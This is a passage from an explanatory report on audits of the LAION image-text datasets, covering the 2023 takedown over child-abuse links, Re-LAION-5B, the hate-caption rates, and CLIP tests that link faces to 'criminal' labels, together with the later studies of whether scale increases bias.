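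On 19 December 2023, LAION took its datasets offline "in an abundance of caution" (LAION, 2023). In its statement, it responded only to the Stanford findings and defended the filters it had used. LAION later complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg a day before publication.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had argued against a takedown, and it had the weakness they predicted, because copies were already in circulation. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone with the full dataset had illegal images unless they had taken "extraordinary measures". But possessing such images is a crime in many countries, so a research licence wouldn't have solved the problem either.

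In August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION had compared the original dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 live links that Stanford had reported. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had sent, which led to private information about children.

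LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. That limit applies only to images its partners already knew about. The fingerprints it used also change completely if a file changes at all, so a resized copy of a known image could go undetected. The PhotoDNA software used in the Stanford study tolerates small changes.

Two of LAION's changes resemble what the 2021 audit had called for. The new filter combines image scores with keywords in the text, and people who want the data must give their affiliation and agree to use it for research, though the new licence, Apache 2.0, again permits commercial use. LAION doesn't attribute either change to the audit. It thanks Stanford and the child-protection organisations but doesn't mention Birhane.

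### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

The 2021 audit had counted captions for three words. In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues set out to label every visible person in LAION-400M. They used a copy downloaded in September 2022, before the takedown, which still had 91% of the original image-caption pairs. Software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough to classify, in 108 million images. To classify perceived gender and race, the team had three AI models label a sample, kept mainly the cases where the models agreed, and trained classifiers on those.

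Two people then checked 648 images. The classifier agreed with them on race about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.64 and 0.65). The labels therefore record how people look to others and are little evidence of how they would describe themselves.

About 42% of the detected people appeared to be men and 35% women. More than half had no clear racial label, and 28% appeared white. The team then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of the matching images with its usual share. The share was 57% higher than usual for men, 51% higher for people who appeared Black, and 206% higher, or about three times the usual share, for people who appeared Middle Eastern. It was 22% lower for people who appeared white. A model trained on these images and captions learns to associate the people pictured with crime, even if the photograph shows a victim,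 a lawyer or an actor rather than a suspect.

The team also used the labels to compare the data with models trained on it. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they measured how often the accompanying images showed women and how strongly CLIP associated the word with women. In a linear fit, the first measure explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the second for one CLIP model, depending on the test pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on parts of LAION-5B, the figure was about 64%. These are correlations across words, so they don't mean that the data caused two-thirds of the bias. The results for race were inconclusive, because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white.

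In their main review of earlier audits, Girrbach and colleagues credit Birhane's ImageNet study and her later work on LAION, but not the October 2021 paper. Their labels also don't cover sexual content, so they can't be used to estimate the overall rate of pornography, which the 2021 count didn't establish.

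## Whether larger datasets contain more hate and produce more biased models

The comparison of LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, which Mozilla credits to Birhane's fellowship, led to three linked papers. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, posted June 2023) examines both the captions in the two datasets and the models trained on them. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) takes the caption study further. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, FAccT 2024) extends the tests to more models.

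### How often the captions are hateful

The team's measure is the Hate Content Rate (HCR), the percentage of sampled captions that a hate-speech classifier scores above a chosen threshold. The classifier is pysentimiento, an open-source program that looks for misogyny and racism. It gives each text three scores between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be hateful, to target particular people and to be aggressive. In the main version of HCR, a caption counts if any of the three scores exceeds the threshold $t$:

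$$\mathrm{HCR}(t)=100\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\max\{h_i,g_i,a_i\}>t\right)$$

$N$ is the number of captions, and $h_i$, $g_i$ and $a_i$ are the hateful, targeted and aggressive scores of caption $i$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One real caption, a headline attacking spending on immigrants, scored 0.90 for hateful, 0.02 for targeted and 0.45 for aggressive. It counts at a threshold of 0.5 because its hateful score is above 0.5.

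LAION distributes LAION-400M in 32 files and LAION-2B-en in 128. The team drew 100,000 captions at random from each file, which gave 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger.

At a threshold of 0.5, HCR, the share of captions flagged, was 0.298% in LAION-400M (95% confidence interval 0.292% to 0.304%) and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en (0.341% to 0.347%). That is a relative increase of about 15%. The papers report 12% because they compare the nearest ends of the two intervals, 0.304% and 0.341%, a deliberately cautious choice.

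The difference between the datasets is unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling. The larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold, and the individual files in each dataset had rates close to that dataset's average.

At these rates, the full LAION-400M dataset would contain about 1.2 million flagged captions, and the full LAION-2B-en about 8 million. At LAION-400M's rate, LAION-2B-en would still have about 6.9 million. Most of the increase therefore comes from having more captions, and the higher rate adds about 1.1 million.

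### Why size may not explain the higher rate

A random tenth of LAION-2B-en should have about the same HCR as the whole, so the rate differs between the datasets because LAION collected or selected different material, not because of size alone. LAION lowered the CLIP cutoff from 0.3 to 0.28, which let in captions that matched their images less well. Birhane and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. Another is that LAION drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl in its search for more pairs.

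They didn't test either explanation. The first would be fairly easy to check. LAION publishes the similarity score of every pair, so anyone could recount the captions in LAION-2B-en that score at least 0.3 and see whether the difference disappears. Two datasets are also too few to establish a "scaling law", which would need a consistent pattern across many sizes.

The classifier also makes mistakes. One caption in the team's examples jokingly begs readers to tell a man to burn his trousers, and it scored 0.517 for aggression, just enough to count as aggressive. Other examples are violent pornography, and few people would dispute that label for them.

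Even a low error rate can distort a count of something rare. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 1,000, those mistakes would make up a third of all the flagged captions in LAION-400M. They would explain the increase only if they were more common in the larger dataset, perhaps because its captions were written in a different style. The confidence intervals don't account for this kind of error. In the NeurIPS paper, Birhane and colleagues say they know of no research on how well pysentimiento handles different varieties of English, and they ask others to repeat the count with other classifiers.

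### Hateful captions on harmless images

The NeurIPS paper also tests whether LAION's image filter catches hateful text. LAION recommends a cutoff of 0.5 for the unsafe-image scores in LAION-2B-en. Of the images above that cutoff, 6.25% had captions that pysentimiento rated as probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the images that passed as safe.

Hateful text is about 26 times as common next to images that fail the filter, but those images are a small part of the dataset. Combined with the overall rate of 0.344%, the figures imply that roughly 70% of the hateful captions would remain after filtering.

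The classifier scores only the image, so it can miss hateful text in the caption. The team found captions describing sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive pictures. Across the whole sample, the image score and the hateful-text score had a correlation of only 0.23.

Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on both text and images, as DataComp did. They also want dataset makers to publish the raw scores, so that someone building a tool to illustrate children's stories can filter more strictly than someone generating stock photographs. They warn that any filter can also remove the language and experiences of marginalised people. This finding is more reliable than the comparison between datasets because it needs only one dataset and doesn't depend on why the rate rose.

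### The face test

To find out whether the larger dataset produced a more biased model, the team adapted a test from OpenAI's original CLIP paper. They used photographs from the Chicago Face Database (CFD), as in the cropping audit.

1. They took the neutral-expression photograph of each of the 597 people and shrank it to the size the model accepts.
2. They chose eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The last seven come from OpenAI's test. They put each label into a sentence, such as "A photo of a criminal".
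3. The model converted every photograph and sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the team computed the cosine similarity between each photograph and each sentence.
4. They turned the eight similarities for each photograph into probabilities that add up to 1, and recorded the label with the highest.

The conversion in step 4 uses a function called softmax. If $c_j$ is the similarity between the photograph and sentence $j$, the probability of that label is

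$$S_j=\frac{e^{100c_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{100c_k}}$$

The factor of 100 magnifies small differences in similarity. If "criminal" has a similarity of 0.24 and "human being" has 0.23, "criminal" gets 2.7 times the probability of "human being". The label with the highest similarity is chosen, however small the difference.

The team ran the test on three versions of ViT-L-14, a CLIP design with 428 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The versions differed only in their training data. The last three columns show the percentage of faces that received each label.

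| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | "Human being", all faces | "Criminal", Black men | "Criminal", Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private dataset | 75.3% | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 73.9% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | 75.4% | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

The model trained on the larger LAION dataset was slightly better at recognising objects and far more likely to match Black faces with "criminal". The average probability it gave "criminal" for Black men also rose, from 0.22 to 0.65, so the increase in matches wasn't only due to "criminal" narrowly beating other labels.

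The model had to match each face to one of eight labels, seven of them insulting. The options didn't include "man", "woman" or "none of these". The test therefore shows which of the eight labels the model matches most closely with a face, and how that changes with the training data, but not how often the model would connect the same face with crime if ordinary descriptions were available.

A forced choice also means that one label can gain only if others lose. In the FAccT paper's breakdown for Black men, "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points, "suspicious person" fell by 65, and "human being" rose by 1, so the model had mostly switched from one negative label to another. The overall fall in "human being" came mainly from white women (down 56 points) and Latina women (down 41).

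### Smaller models moved the other way

In the FAccT paper, Birhane and colleagues ran the same test on 14 models. These were saved versions of five designs, only three of which had versions trained on both LAION datasets. ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32 have about 150 million parameters each, roughly a third as many as ViT-L-14. The table gives the percentage of each group labelled "criminal" by models trained on LAION-400M, then by models trained on LAION-2B-en.

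| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89 → 49 | 99 → 80 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 84 → 38 | 98 → 51 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 63 → 27 | 89 → 33 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 42 → 10 | 89 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 44 → 33 | 81 → 8 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 21 → 14 | 16 → 1 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 13 → 21 | 9 → 1 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 7 → 2 | 11 → 0 | 0 → 7 |

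(Black men start at 12% for ViT-L-14 here and at 14% in the 2023 paper, apparently because the later paper averages two saved versions.)

More data made the "criminal" label more common in the large design and less common in the two small ones, except for white women in ViT-B-16, so the data alone doesn't determine the result. The claim that larger models get worse also generalizes from a single large design, ViT-L-14, which has more parameters than the others and cuts images into smaller squares before processing them.

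The improvement in the smaller models is only partly reassuring. In ViT-B-32, most of the Black women who were no longer labeled "criminal" were labeled "suspicious person" instead, and the rate of that label rose by 62 points. In the same design, the gap between Black and white men in the "criminal" rate grew from 10 points to 46, because the label became much rarer for white men than for Black men. Both groups had started near 100%, which left little room for a gap. The gap grew from 4 points to 16 in ViT-L-14 and narrowed slightly, from 26 to 23, in ViT-B-16.

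The jump for white men in ViT-L-14, from 8% to 61%, suggests that something besides race affected the results. Everyone in the CFD photographs faces the camera with a neutral expression, in an identical grey T-shirt, against a white background. The pictures look somewhat like police mugshots, and this format might affect a model trained on more mugshots. The papers report no test of this.

The FAccT abstract also reports that animal labels became less common with more data. The decrease was tiny because almost no faces received those labels to begin with. The published breakdown shows changes only in ViT-B-32, where the rate fell by between 1 and 2 points for each of three groups, or about one photograph per group.

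Birhane and colleagues warn that changing the labels, the sentence template or the model design could "trivially" flip the results. But they argue that the harm is hard to avoid, because they followed the standard instructions at every step and used very simple photographs. The 2023 paper gave the same warning, with the smaller ViT-B designs as an example, and the 2024 results support it.

Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the paper with a headline that stated, as a general rule, that larger training datasets make models more likely to classify people of color as criminals. The announcement reported that the probability of this classification rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the "larger ViT-L models". It left out the next sentence of the paper's abstract, which reports falls of 20% and 47% for the same groups in smaller models. The two falls come from ViT-B-32. All four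 figures are percentage-point changes, and the rate for Black men in ViT-L-14 increased more than sixfold.

### Independent tests of scale and bias

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) later tested the same LAION pair with different photographs: 10,954 portraits from the FairFace collection and 4,934 pictures of people in various scenes from the PATA collection. They compared how often a model matched each racial group with crime. If it did so for 12% of one group and 8% of another, the gap is (12 − 8)/8, or 0.5. They averaged this gap over all pairs of groups.

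| Model and photographs | Racial gap, 400M → 2B | Images matched with crime, 400M → 2B |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14, FairFace | 2.76 → 4.02 | 3% → 3% |
| ViT-L-14, PATA | 2.18 → 4.64 | 8% → 7% |
| ViT-B-32, FairFace | 1.64 → 1.30 | 6% → 5% |
| ViT-B-32, PATA | 0.69 → 1.34 | 8% → 7% |

These results support the claim that the larger LAION dataset made ViT-L-14 treat racial groups less equally, but not that it made the model label people as criminals more often overall. The rates of 3% to 8% are far below the 77% in the CFD test, which shows that the choice of photographs and labels matters a great deal. When so few images receive a label, relabeling a few can change the relative gap considerably.

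Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied stereotypes beyond crime in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*. They tested 43 CLIP models on 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people had rated each face on 34 attributes, including age, happiness and trustworthiness. They measured how closely each model's associations followed the human ratings.

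Increasing the training data from 80 million pairs to 400 million brought the models clearly closer to people's judgements on 17 of the 34 attributes. From 400 million to 2 billion, the step Birhane's team studied, most attributes showed no significant change, but trustworthiness and sexuality were exceptions. Agreeing with people about an attribute such as hair colour only makes a model accurate, but nobody can read trustworthiness or sexuality from a face. The result therefore supports a narrower version of Birhane's claim, that models can learn subtler prejudices from larger datasets.

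One comparison in this study comes closer to isolating the effect of dataset size. The 80-million-pair dataset is a subset of LAION-2B-en, so both were filtered with the same CLIP cutoff. Wolfe and colleagues found that models trained on the full dataset grouped the attributes much more as humans do than models trained on the subset did, for instance by linking gender, sexuality and age.

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They used 26 tests of whether a model associates one group more closely than another with pleasant things. The choice of dataset had a significant effect on these associations, but dataset size did not. This counts against a general rule that more data means more bias. But their analysis combines tests of race, gender and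 age with tests of harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, so it could miss an effect specific to race.

The largest of these studies had results more favourable to scale. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models on two tasks in which misleading clues can cause errors. In one, the model must tell blonde hair from other hair colours, although blonde men are rare in the data. In the other, it must recognise a type of car pasted onto an unsuitable background, such as a country car on a city street. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst.

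Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.57 on hair and 0.41 on cars. Model size correlated with scores at 0.48 on hair but only 0.05 on cars. Average worst-group accuracy differed little between models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, at 79% and 76% on hair and 60% and 62% on cars. These tasks have correct answers and don't involve racial stereotypes, so they neither confirm nor refute the CFD results.

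The two largest studies' findings on filtering also seem to conflict, but both can be right. Sarridis and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on cars of 79% for a carefully selected dataset and 54% for an unfiltered one of similar size. Ghate and colleagues found the strongest associations in models trained on DFN, a family of datasets selected by a neural network to improve accuracy. Selecting clearer image-text pairs can help a model recognise a car in an unusual place without removing captions that repeat a stereotype, and may even help the model learn the stereotype more efficiently.

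None of these four studies measured hateful captions, so they don't test the HCR comparison. Birhane's team also didn't trace the "criminal" labels to the captions that pysentimiento flagged. Researchers could test for a link by training the same model on LAION-2B-en with and without those captions and repeating the face test.
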